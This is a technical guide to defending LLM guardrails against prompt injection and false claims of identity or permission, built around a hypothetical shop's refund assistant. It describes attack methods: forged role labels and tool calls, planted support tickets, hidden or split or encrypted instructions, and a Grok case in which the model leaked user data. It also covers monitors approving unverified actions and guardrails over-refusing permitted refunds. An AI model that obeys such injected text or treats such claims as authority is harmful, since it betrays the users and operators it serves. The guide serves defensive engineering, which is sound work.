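The model itself can leak such a secret. AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* describes a related defence in which the tags are for the model rather than the guardrail. The developer adds a random sequence, fixed for the whole session, to the tags around the instructions and tells the model to obey only instructions inside those tags. If the model uses the tags in an answer, the user learns the sequence and can forge the tags in the next message. The forged tags may work better than ordinary ones because the developer has told the model to obey instructions inside them.

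To fix this, AWS wrapped all the instructions in a single tag containing only the random sequence. In its tests on an application built with a Claude model, the model stopped revealing the sequence, but that result depends on how one model behaved. Using a new sequence for each request is more reliable, because the application no longer accepts the old one by the time a user has read it.

### Role labels

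Chat interfaces label each message with a role. "System" marks the developer's instructions, "user" the customer's messages, "assistant" the model's earlier replies and "tool" the results of tool calls. Models give system messages the most weight. Microsoft advises developers who use its Agent Framework to keep all untrusted input out of system messages and to treat the other three roles as untrusted. That includes the assistant's replies, which may repeat text an attacker wrote.

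Guardrails can also use the roles to decide what to examine. LiteLLM has an option to skip system messages and another to skip tool messages. An administrator can set each option for the whole gateway or for a single guardrail, and the guardrail's setting takes priority. The model still receives the skipped text. F5's AI Gateway has a similar option to skip system messages in its injection check. According to F5's *Module 7*, this option is on by default, so system messages go unchecked unless an administrator turns it off.

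Presidio and Bedrock support both of LiteLLM's options, the check for leaked passwords and keys supports only the one for tool messages, and several outside products support neither. Two guardrails on the same request may therefore examine different text.

The effect of filtering out system messages also depends on the message format. OpenAI's format puts the system prompt in the message list with the customer's messages, while Anthropic's puts it in a separate top-level field. In *feat(guardrails): optional skip system message in unified guardrail inputs*, LiteLLM contributor Sameerlite (2026) proposed the option to skip system messages. An automated reviewer remarked that this filtering would normally have no effect in Anthropic's format, because its message lists contain no system entries.

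Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes system entries inside the message list, which let an application add an instruction partway through a conversation without paying full price to process the earlier part again. The model treats such an entry as coming from the operator, the business that runs the application. The entry takes precedence over the top-level system prompt in the turns that follow.

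When the skip option is on, LiteLLM's Anthropic-format route skips only the top-level system field. It treats system entries in the message list as client input and still scans them. Otherwise, a caller could label an attack "system" so that the guardrail would ignore it and the model would give it extra weight. Some of these entries contain text from users. Claude Code, for example, uses them to pass on corrections that the user types while a tool is running.

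The extra scanning can block harmless requests, so LiteLLM suggests an experimental setting for Bedrock guardrails that sends only the latest user message for checking. This stops the false alarms but leaves the system entries unchecked again. The shop should not use it on a route where callers can add system entries.

Tool results cause a similar difficulty, because Anthropic's format places them inside user messages. Anai-Guo (2026) reported in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks* that LiteLLM's code for reading these messages looked for text in a field called "text", but tool results keep theirs in "content". Every guardrail that relied on this code silently skipped them. The first version of the proposed fix scanned the results but wrote any redactions to the wrong field, so the model would still have received the original text. After this was corrected, a reviewer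 found that the code now scanned tool results even if the administrator had chosen to skip tool messages, because it checked that setting only for messages with the "tool" role.

### When the caller writes the roles

On LiteLLM's OpenAI-format route, the skip option covers every system message in the list, whoever wrote it. If the shop let the browser send the complete list, a customer could label a message "system" and avoid the check. The Anthropic-format route is safer only if the shop controls the top-level system field. If the browser builds the whole request, a customer could fill in that field too, and LiteLLM would skip it.

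Callers can misuse the other roles too. In its security advice for AG-UI, a protocol that connects user interfaces to agents, Microsoft warns that a hostile client can forge assistant messages to rewrite the conversation's history, or tool messages to simulate a result. At the shop, a customer could invent an earlier turn in which the assistant approved the refund, or a delivery record showing that the kettle never arrived.

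A forged tool call may be worse, because it might run without the model having proposed it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, checks the last message in the history for a tool call to run, so a forged refund order there might reach the payment tool. The guidance for Strands Agents is to build the history from the application's own records. If developers must accept history that a caller can influence, the guidance is to remove any tool calls at the end of it.

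Skipping earlier turns on the assumption that the guardrail has already checked them is also unsafe, because a forged turn was never checked. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a better way to avoid repeated checks. LiteLLM stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, for each piece that passes the check. On later turns, it sends Bedrock only the pieces whose hashes are new to that session. A forged or edited turn produces a new hash, so LiteLLM sends it to be checked. LiteLLM recommends the full scan for policies that have to judge new text together with the earlier conversation.

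AI SDK, a JavaScript toolkit for LLM applications, used to accept system entries in the message list without warning. The security company Aikido classed this as a medium-risk vulnerability in versions up to 6.0.169, because many applications forward a user's messages directly. The next version gave a warning by default. According to AI SDK's *Prompts*, the toolkit now rejects system entries in the message list unless the developer explicitly allows them.

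A guardrail can also ignore the labels. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a function that runs checks without a stored guardrail. AWS's *Concepts* explains that the sender labels each message as system, user or assistant. There is no label for tool results. When LiteLLM calls this function, it submits all input as user content, so a false "system" label cannot help an attacker, but the developer's own system prompt may trigger the filter again.

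### Search results marked as trusted

The exemptions described so far are a risk mainly when a caller can change the labels. But exempting search results creates a gap even if the shop writes every label itself.

Suppose a shop's prompt contains a 2,000-character system prompt, 3,600 characters of old tickets and a 400-character customer question. If the shop tags only the question, the guardrail examines 400 of 6,000 characters, or about 7%. It skips the tickets, which strangers wrote and which make up 60% of the prompt. Someone who plants an instruction in a ticket therefore doesn't need to disguise it. The customer's harmless question passes the check, so the log shows that the guardrail ran and found nothing.

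AWS's suggestion to skip search results applies to "trusted documentation sources", which might cover the shop's help pages but not its tickets, since the shop didn't write everything in them. A developer who thinks of both as "our own database" could easily miss the difference.

AWS's newer security guidance is much stricter. Its *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* tells developers to run prompt-attack detection on all retrieved content before it reaches an agent, and calls retrieval the surface they most commonly miss. On AWS's maturity scale for agent security, a system that checks only direct user messages and trusts retrieved content and tool results is at the lowest level. *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE, recommends tagging any text that includes outside data as user input.

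For the shop, the stricter advice is right for tickets and safer for help pages too. It means checking more text and probably getting more false alarms. Scanning may still miss the planted instruction, but exempting the text that contains it removes any chance of catching it.

### Assigning labels on the server

The server that builds the shop's requests should also decide each text's role, and whether it is exempt from examination, based on where the text came from. It should label anything the customer typed as "user". Microsoft likewise recommends that AG-UI applications use a trusted server to build the messages and control the tools and stored state.

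| Text | Role that the server assigns | Check for injection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions from the shop's code | System | Exempt |
| Customer's name, order note or preference | User, never system | Yes |
| Customer's new message | User, whatever label the browser sent | Yes |
| Earlier turns | The roles in the shop's own stored copy | Skip only text that passed before and has not changed |
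| Help pages and old tickets | Tool | Yes |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Developers often write a system prompt with gaps for the customer's name or preferences, and anything that fills a gap is exempt too. In an example from GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, which analyses source code for security flaws, a visitor chooses the assistant's persona. The safe version checks the choice against a short list of permitted values before adding it to the system prompt. The shop could accept a choice of language in the same way, but it could not list every customer's name.

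The stored conversation also needs protection, so only the shop's application should be able to write to it. Microsoft warns that someone who gains control of the stored conversation could change the roles in it to give a message more trust. If labels have to pass through systems that the shop does not control, the shop can sign them cryptographically so that the receiver can detect changes.

The server should also escape reserved markers, altering them so that software no longer treats them as boundaries. These markers include Bedrock's tag prefix, the markers that separate messages in the model's own format, and any delimiters the shop invented. Escaping is better than deleting when users have a good reason to write about such markers, as programmers do. The server should decode the text first, then escape it, then add its own tags and labels. Otherwise, a later decoding step could restore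 a marker that was still encoded when the server escaped the text.

Modern chat software gives some protection against forged markers by starting each message with a special token that ordinary text cannot produce. If someone types the marker's characters, the software converts them into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore identify every speaker from the real markers alone, but in practice models also use other clues.

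Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, placed imitation markers and a fake user message inside tool results. In their own tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's task 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than 95% of the time. These were ordinary tasks that the models would also have done for a real user. On AgentDojo, a public set of injection tests, six models followed the fake user 63% to 104% as often as they followed a real user who made the same harmful request.

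The experiments put the attacker's text into the tool result unescaped, so they don't measure how much escaping would help. Edelman and colleagues also trained a model to resist messages that imitated a user's content, but it remained vulnerable to imitation markers. That is a reason to escape markers even when the developer has trained the model against injection.

Escaping leaves the writing style unchanged, and that style can also signal a role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to measure which role the model assigned to text. Text in a user's style scored an average of 74% on the "user" probe with the correct role markers and 75% with no markers. A planted ticket that reads like a customer's request may therefore influence the model as a real request would, even when it is correctly labelled "tool".

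The shop can check its tagging on live traffic. With each response, Bedrock can return a trace that gives the number of characters the guardrail examined and the total number. In AWS's Converse example, the guardrail examined 39 of 72 characters because it checked the request and skipped a 33-character instruction from the developer. AWS's *Test your guardrail* lists the same two numbers for InvokeModel. The shop's server can compare the length of the text it tagged with the number of characters examined. If the guardrail examined less, something in the text probably closed a tag early.

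## How can a guardrail tell whether a claim of identity or permission is true?

A guardrail can learn from a correct role label who wrote a piece of text, but not whether the text is true. A customer can write that they work for the shop, or that a manager has approved the refund. The same claim can arrive as metadata, such as an "approved" field that the customer's browser fills in. Metadata is *asserted* if its only support is that someone sent it. It becomes *verified* when a component outside the sender's control checks it against something the sender could not have written.

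Claims of identity and permission need separate checks. Authentication establishes who somebody is, and authorisation establishes what they may do. A customer who has signed in is authenticated but not authorised to approve their own refund.

A guardrail can accept a false claim, so that the shop pays a refund nobody approved. It can also misread a true claim, and allow a refund that the manager's approval did not cover or block one that it did. A more capable model should misread true claims less often, but it has less of an advantage against false ones, because a well-made lie may contain no clue that it is false.

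### Believing a false claim

Language models usually reject a bare claim of identity, but some accept it once the user passes a test the model wrote. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, claimed to be a developer of each of five models, and none accepted this. They then asked each model to write a test that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT set questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 set a test, graded answers that drew on public information, and accepted the claim.

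The false "verified" label did little damage in this experiment. Qwen and Mistral replied that it gave the user no new access, and Llama still refused to reveal host names and keys. But the researchers observed no tool use, and Qwen and Mistral were only describing their own behaviour. At the shop, the label would become dangerous if the application saved "verified staff member" in the conversation's record and the refund tool later relied on it. Abbas and Xu conclude that a model's dialogue must never create or change a user's identity or permissions.

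An agent may also make the right check in one conversation and skip it in the next. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone on the chat platform Discord changed their display name to that of the agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent checked the account's user ID and detected the trick. In a new private channel, it had no record of this, accepted the name and began preparing to shut down the system. The paper suggests putting the owner's user ID, which cannot change, in the agent's instructions. A shop can go further by comparing IDs in its own code, so that the check doesn't depend on the model.

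A guardrail can accept an unsupported claim even when nobody lies. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, studied what happens when one component passes on a claim but drops the note that it is unverified. Eleven models acted as safety monitors and judged 40 risky actions, including a $480 refund described in a support ticket. For each action, Hu varied whether the monitor read no claim of authorisation, a claim marked "unverified", the same claim without the mark, or a claim marked "verified". The table shows how often four of the monitors approved the actions.

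| Monitor | No claim | Marked "unverified" | No mark | Marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

These monitors treated a claim with no mark almost the same as one marked "verified". The mark was only a word in the note, so an attacker who could write the note could also have added it. The mark had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-3B, and any mention of authorisation raised its approval rate from 4% to 99%.

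Ordinary processing often removes the mark. Summarising models lost it in 10% to 13% of outputs, and models that shorten notes for an agent's memory lost the mark's meaning in 36% to 90%. When Hu connected a summariser, a memory and a monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims solved the problem for two models, made it worse for a third, and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

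Most of these monitors were small open models, and a stronger one might do better, but the largest shift was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the two hosted models. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data that the monitor reads directly, but did not build or test such a system.

### Misreading a true claim

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen et al., 2026) tests how well guardrails interpret evidence of permission. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has 50 written scenarios. Each combines one operation with four sets of evidence, two that permit the operation and two that forbid it. For example, an employee with delegated authority may issue a refund, but not after the delegation is revoked. A guardrail that always allows or always blocks an operation therefore gets half the cases wrong. Three annotators with security experience independently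 labelled the 200 cases and agreed on 186.

The researchers used ten scenarios to check that their software worked and the other 40 to create 160 test inputs, half permitted and half forbidden. If a guardrail allowed an operation, the test software carried it out in a local environment.

| Guardrail configuration | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Permitted operations allowed (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
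|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check, using Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges text against a developer's policy, both matched every label. Nemotron, a safety model from NVIDIA, also received a policy but allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, which the researchers included as a control, allowed 72, which is less surprising because it looks only for harmful content. The models ran with different prompts and reasoning settings, so the table does not rank the underlying models.

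A second part of the benchmark uses 1,215 test requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that decide access by formal rules. The programs supply the correct answers. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of the requests, Safeguard on 84.2% and Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4%. Qwen3.5-9B was too permissive and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. Safeguard was too strict and refused 174 of the 767 permitted ones. In one case, Diana asked to view an expense she had submitted. The rules let submitters edit and editors view, so she was allowed to view it, but Safeguard denied the request.

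OpenFGA and Cedar give exact answers to authorization requests. An organization that already keeps its permissions in such a system should query it directly and reserve the model for permissions that exist only in prose.

### Blocked without a decision

A guardrail may block a forbidden refund without having judged it. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review listing the policy's requirements, the findings, the evidence and the decision. In three runs of 160 responses each, 117, 121 and 124 responses contained no usable decision. The larger Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning turned off, failed to give a usable decision in 48 to 50. The responses had not reached the length limit. In an earlier run with the smaller model, almost all the failures were syntax errors in the lists of evidence.

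The test system fails closed, so every malformed response blocked the operation. In that earlier run, structured review let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but the model correctly refused only 22 of them. Formatting errors blocked the other 58. The guardrail also blocked 70 of the 80 permitted operations.

The researchers fixed this with schema decoding, which restricts the model to valid output while it generates. Every response then contained a usable decision, and the number of permitted operations that went through rose from 10 to 71, while still no forbidden ones did. Compared with a prompt that asked only for a decision, schema decoding let through 13 permitted operations that the prompt had not, but stopped two that the prompt had let through. One of those two was a $75 refund to the customer's original card by an employee authorized to refund up to $100.

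A shop that looked only at the totals would see an improvement and miss the broken refund. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend deciding before any change to a guardrail which permitted requests must still work afterwards, and counting unusable responses separately from refusals.

Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. The researchers combined saved decisions from the 1,215 requests, allowing an operation only if every reviewer agreed. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the one wrong approval but vetoed 171 permitted requests. The second reviewer is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful approval harms the shop more than 171 times as much as a wrongful refusal.

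That figure applies to the test, where 37% of the requests were forbidden. If a share π of real requests is forbidden, and the error rates stay the same, the break-even cost is

171 × (448/767) × (1 − π)/π,

or about 9,900 units when π is 1%. This is only a rough guide, because the benefit in the calculation comes from a single wrong approval. A second reviewer is more useful behind a weak first one. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and vetoed only eight permitted requests.

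The benchmark's labels assume that the supplied evidence is true. The cases vary the scope, status or issuer of a permission, or add irrelevant evidence. The paper does not mention forged permissions, so the benchmark may not test for them, and even a guardrail with a perfect score might accept one. If a customer pastes in a forged approval worded exactly like a genuine one, the guardrail needs information from outside the text to tell them apart.

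### Looking up the facts

The most direct remedy is to ignore the claim and consult the shop's own records. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a guardrail that does this before each tool call. Suppose the shop's assistant proposes a £30 refund for the kettle. LEANGUARD intercepts the call and treats its contents as untrusted. An adapter, which is trusted code written for the shop's systems, then reads the database to find out who placed the order, whether it arrived and how the customer paid. LEANGUARD applies the shop's rules to those facts and allows the call only if all of these conditions hold:

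- at least one rule permits this kind of action;
- every requirement that applies is met;
- no rule forbids the action;
- no check ended in an error, for example because data was missing.

An attacker could write in a planted ticket that the customer had approved the refund, but LEANGUARD never accepts text in a tool result as evidence. If a requirement isn't met, LEANGUARD can report it to the agent with a suggested remedy, such as asking the customer to confirm.

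The rules are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that LEANGUARD's decisions always agree with the formal meaning of its rules. The proof does not cover whether the rules express what the shop wants, or whether the adapter reads the database correctly.

The researchers tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Without it, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, and with it they carried out none, as the design guarantees. The calls it stopped included 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 calls involving records belonging to someone else. It also stopped 65 returns that broke the payment rules. For 64 of these, the researchers later showed that a refund to the original payment method would have been acceptable.

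Overall task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LEANGUARD explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. In the retail tasks, which most resemble the shop's, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which may explain part of that drop.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect injection from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read data, so their success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are more informative because few of them required changing data. In telecom, the success rate of direct injection fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%. LEANGUARD checks only tool calls, and had much less effect on attacks that did harm through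 the agent's reply.

For the shop's refund, a lookup can establish who owns the order, what it cost and whether the shop has already refunded it. But a lookup is only as reliable as whoever wrote the record, so it can't confirm that the kettle arrived broken. Even if the database contains a reason for the return, the customer typed it.

Consent is difficult for the same reason, since someone has to turn "yes, go ahead" into a record. In the τ²-bench tests, a separate model call stood in for a trusted confirmation screen. It sometimes recorded consent incorrectly, and one of its approvals left out the customer's payment limit. If the customer instead clicked a button next to the exact amount on the shop's own page, no model would have to interpret the conversation.

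### Signing the label

Text often passes through several systems before it reaches the guardrail, and a label could change on the way. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes that the application sign each label together with the text it describes. The application wraps every piece of the prompt in a "fence" that contains the text C and metadata M. The metadata gives the type of content and a trust rating, and may add the source and the time. The signature is

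σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M)),

where SK is the application's private key, ‖ means joining the two pieces, and H is a hash function.

The gateway recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed even one character of the text or label, the check fails and the gateway rejects the whole prompt. An attacker cannot copy the "trusted" label from the system prompt onto a ticket, because the signature covers both the label and the text. A fence remains hard to forge even after an attacker has seen one, unlike the random tags that mark text for checking. Creating and checking the fences took about 2 milliseconds per request.

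Peh hid 300 injections in restaurant reviews that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to score. Of these, 260 succeeded without fences and none succeeded with them. But the fenced prompts also began with instructions to ignore any commands in untrusted text. Peh did not test those instructions with unsigned labels, so the experiment does not show how much the signatures contributed. None of these injections tried to forge a label. Peh tested forgery once, and the gateway rejected the forged label. One test is weak evidence that the software has no mistakes, but the difficulty of forging a signature depends on the cryptography and on keeping the key secret.

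Signed text can still be harmful. Suppose the shop's server retrieves the planted ticket, labels it "untrusted" and signs it. The signature is valid because the server did attach that label to that text. The gateway then passes the ticket to the model with the malicious instruction intact, and the model may obey it.

A wrong label is worse, because the gateway would accept it. If a developer rated everything in the shop's database "trusted", the server would sign the planted ticket with that rating. Peh suggests rating content from authenticated users as "partially trusted", but an attacker can open an account too.

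### Verifying who is asking

An identity token lets the shop ignore any claims in a message about who sent it. When the customer logs in, the shop's identity service issues a signed token containing an account number and an expiry time. The gateway checks the signature and expiry time on every request. The shop's server then passes the account number to the refund tool in a field that neither the browser nor the model can write to. A customer can still type that they are an administrator, but the tool takes their role from the staff records.

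Employees and agents often act for someone else, so the shop also has to verify the delegation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) sets out conditions for an agent to use a permission on a user's behalf. The user must own the agent and have delegated that permission to it, and the delegation must have started and not have expired or been revoked. The shop has to check for revocation when it pays the refund, since a manager may have withdrawn the permission after the agent logged in.

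The same paper defines impersonation as a case where the proof of identity passes its check but the identifier belongs to someone else. The server therefore has to confirm both that the signature is valid and that the identity in the token is the one making the request. If a thief copies a simple login token, the shop will treat the thief as the customer until the token expires or someone revokes it.

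Even a correctly identified customer may ask for something they should not get. Pai and Xian (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested four banking agents on 107 simulated frauds and summarised the problem as "authentication is not authorization". In some scenarios, the caller has stolen enough personal details to pass the basic identity check. In others, a fraudster has persuaded the real customer to make a payment. The agents each handled between 49% and 65% of the scenarios safely.

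Some scenarios depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. A caller might give a recovery code that is almost right, then give the correct one. The near miss suggests that the caller is guessing, but an agent that judges only the latest message would accept the correct code. The shop should therefore store failed attempts where its identity check can read them.

Pai and Xian call these results preliminary. They ran each scenario once and relied on a language model to grade the transcripts, without the planned automatic check of tool calls and account changes. They also did not test matching requests from honest customers, so an agent could have scored well by refusing too much.

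For the refund, a token reliably identifies the account, but it doesn't prove that the kettle was broken or that a manager agreed to pay. It also doesn't protect against the planted ticket, because the honest customer's token is valid.

### Reusing a genuine approval

An approval can be genuine and still authorise the wrong payment. Suppose a manager approves a £30 refund for the kettle. An attacker might try to replay the approval to obtain a second £30, or attach it to a £300 refund for another order. A signature check alone would not detect the replay, because the approval is authentic. Peh's published procedure verifies each fence separately and does not check its age. A signed approval could therefore pass again a month later, or in another customer's conversation.

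The shop can prevent this by tying each approval to one exact action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty, 2026) describes a design in which a gateway that the agent cannot reach stores the proposed call and creates the approval message from it. The approver's phone signs a hash of that call, and the gateway executes only the stored version. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack pairs from AgentDojo, this design stopped attackers from substituting another action, replaying an approval or using it beyond its scope. Approvals not tied to an action allowed all three attacks every time.

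The design does not stop an approver from agreeing to requests they should refuse. Attacks that flooded a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the same machine. A shop could therefore start with such a screen, and should limit how many requests an approver receives.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) explains that making approval tokens single-use only stops an old token from being reused. If the manager clicks once but a network retry causes the server to issue two tokens, each is new and could release £30. The server therefore has to count payments against the manager's confirmation rather than against the token, and recognise a retry as the same confirmation.

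Sankar and colleagues handle replay in a similar way. LEANGUARD ties a confirmation to the action, its arguments, the details shown to the customer and the state of the relevant records, and accepts it only once. If the order changes after the customer confirms, the confirmation no longer applies. LEANGUARD also records each call before making it. If the payment system then times out and it is unclear whether the £30 went through, LEANGUARD treats the confirmation as used and does not retry automatically. An honest customer may then have to wait while someone checks. The shop can shorten the wait by giving every refund a unique number and having the payment system reject duplicates.

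The shop needs more than one of these remedies, because a refund request contains several claims and each has a different source of proof.

| Claim | Where the shop should look |
|---|---|
| "This is my account." | The login token |
| "I bought this kettle for £30." | The order record, matched to the account in the token |
| "I work for the shop." | The staff record for that account |
| "A manager approved this refund." | An unused approval for this exact refund, created on the shop's own page |
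| "The kettle arrived broken." | Evidence from someone other than the customer, such as a courier's report |

The shop will often have no independent evidence that the kettle was broken. It then has to set its refund limit at the amount it is willing to pay on a customer's word.

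## How do instructions in retrieved content get past a filter?

A valid login and an accurate order record don't protect the shop against the planted ticket, because the customer who triggers it is honest. The attack has to get through five stages. The attacker takes part only in the first, and the shop's software carries out the rest.

| Stage | At the shop | The attack fails here if |
|---|---|---|
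| 1. Someone places the text | An attacker files a ticket about a kettle and includes an instruction for the assistant | Outsiders cannot write to the archive |
| 2. The system retrieves it | Weeks later, another customer complains about the same kettle, and the search returns the ticket | Other tickets match the search better |
| 3. A filter examines it, or doesn't | The injection check runs on the ticket, or only on the customer's message | The filter flags the ticket and the application removes it |
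| 4. The model treats it as an instruction | The model proposes a refund that the customer did not request | The model reads the sentence as part of an old complaint |
| 5. A tool acts | The payment system sends the money | A check on the refund rejects it |

The ticket stays in the archive, so the attacker gets another attempt each time a search returns it. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would exceed 50% on the 69th attempt. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that ignores a sentence once will probably ignore it again, but the attacker can also file more tickets with different wording.

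Since Greshake and colleagues first described indirect prompt injection in 2023, vendors have introduced filters for retrieved text. Microsoft announced one in March 2024 as an extension of its existing jailbreak detector (Zarfati, 2024). Developers have also trained models to resist instructions in data, but they have given assistants more tools that an injection could misuse. The weakness remains, and Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

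### Text that the filter never receives

A filter that checks only the customer's message cannot catch instructions in the ticket. Microsoft's injection filter, Prompt Shields, has one check for attacks by the user and another for attacks in documents. In Foundry, the first runs only on user input, while the second can also run on tool responses. If the shop turned on only the first, the customer's question would pass and the ticket would go unchecked. Exempting search results has the same effect, so the shop should check every retrieved text. When Prompt Shields misses an attack, Microsoft advises developers to confirm that the check runs at the point where the attack came in.

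Even if the filter receives the document, the model may receive a different version. A web page's source code and response headers can contain text that browsers do not display. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 15,387 injections from the public web. About 70% were in places that browsers never show, such as headers, comments and data meant for search engines. Including text hidden with styling, 87% were invisible. A filter that checked only the visible page would miss all of these, but a model that read the source could still follow them.

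The filter should therefore receive exactly the text that the model will receive. How the application prepares that text also matters. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection and presented in four forms.

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
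| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Their explanation is that plain text doesn't show that the passage was hidden, so the instruction looks like part of the article. The low figures for the HTML source and the full response are partly misleading, because many of those pages exceeded the model's input limit and it produced no usable summary for them. An application could avoid both problems by deleting hidden text and then converting the rest to plain text.

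That would not remove an instruction in plain view. Visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, in *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 analysis by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The two studies drew on different samples, and Khodayari and colleagues found about half of their injections in response headers, which a site's operator controls. Someone who files a ticket cannot set response headers, so the shop should expect visible injections to be more common than the web study suggests.

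Pictures can create the same gap. Customers may send the shop photographs of broken kettles, and these can contain writing that a text filter doesn't process but a model that accepts images may read. The shop can run text recognition on each photograph and send the result to the filter. That software may miss words that the model can read, so the shop should still treat a photograph that passes as untrusted.

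### Text that looks harmless

A filter that receives only a passage has to judge it without knowing the user's task. One of Microsoft's examples of a document attack is a request to publish a security notice on the company blog. A manager could legitimately send the same request to an assistant that runs the blog. To tell the two apart, the filter needs to know who wrote the passage and what the user asked for.

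Scans of the web show that wording alone often can't distinguish an injection from harmless text. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 31,206 matches, but after reviewing the context they judged only 49% to be injections. The others included tutorials, code samples and news articles about the subject. Most matches were also harmless in *AI threats in the wild*, Google's April 2026 search of the public web. Google's researchers used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fit the surrounding document, then reviewed the results themselves.

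The shop could do something similar by giving its filter the ticket, the ticket's source and the customer's question. This takes longer than matching phrases.

Context helps less when the instruction resembles ordinary business text. Suppose the ticket states that refunds for this kettle no longer need a check. That reads like a staff note and contains no suspicious phrase. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals already sell a tool that puts instructions into calendar invitations, where they look like a meeting agenda. Of the wording methods Unit 42 saw, it classed 85.2% as social engineering, which includes posing as a security update or a routine compliance task.

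Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that told the model outright to replace its task, and 99% of the injections they found did so. This seems to be the opposite result, but they acknowledge that their method can miss implicit instructions. A filter tuned on such a collection could get excellent scores and still miss an injection like the polite ticket.

No filter can reliably judge such cases by their wording, so the software should take the refund rule from the shop's own records, not from a ticket.

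A filter may also miss an instruction because of its language. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested its filter, and warns that quality varies in others. The assistant's model may understand many more languages. A shop with Polish customers should test the filter in Polish, or translate tickets before checking them.

### Text that becomes readable after the check

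Search systems often cut documents into short passages and return the best matches. If the filter checks each passage separately, an instruction that spans two of them may look harmless in both. The model receives the passages together and can follow the whole instruction. Unit 42 saw a similar method within single web pages that split a command across several page elements, which a filter that checks each element separately is unlikely to catch. This method accounted for only 1.8% of the wording methods.

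The remedy is to join the passages in the order the model will receive them, then check them again. Prompt Shields rejects text that is too long, so a developer may have to divide the joined text into blocks. The blocks should overlap, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. Overlapping still fails if the two halves of an instruction are far apart, for example in two tickets with several others between them. Retrieving fewer tickets would help, because all of them might then fit into one check.

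Some text is unreadable when the filter runs and becomes readable later. Unit 42 describes a web page whose script decoded hidden instructions only after a delay, so a scan of the original source would have found nothing suspicious. The application should let the page finish loading, then filter the text it extracts for the model.

Anyone can reverse a simple encoding without a key, and models can often do so without running a program. The decoded text then never appears outside the model for a filter to check, so the application has to decode the text before filtering it. If the result contains more encoded text, the application has to decode that too.

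### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

Encryption can defeat this remedy because ordinary filters do not run the program needed to decrypt the text. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), published in August by the security company Adversa AI, describes such an attack on Grok, xAI's chat assistant.

In the demonstration, a user asked Grok to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted text, the key, and a request to decrypt the text. Grok decrypted it with its code tool, which runs programs in a restricted environment, and the program's output contained the attacker's instructions. Grok followed them and sent the user's data to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contained the data.

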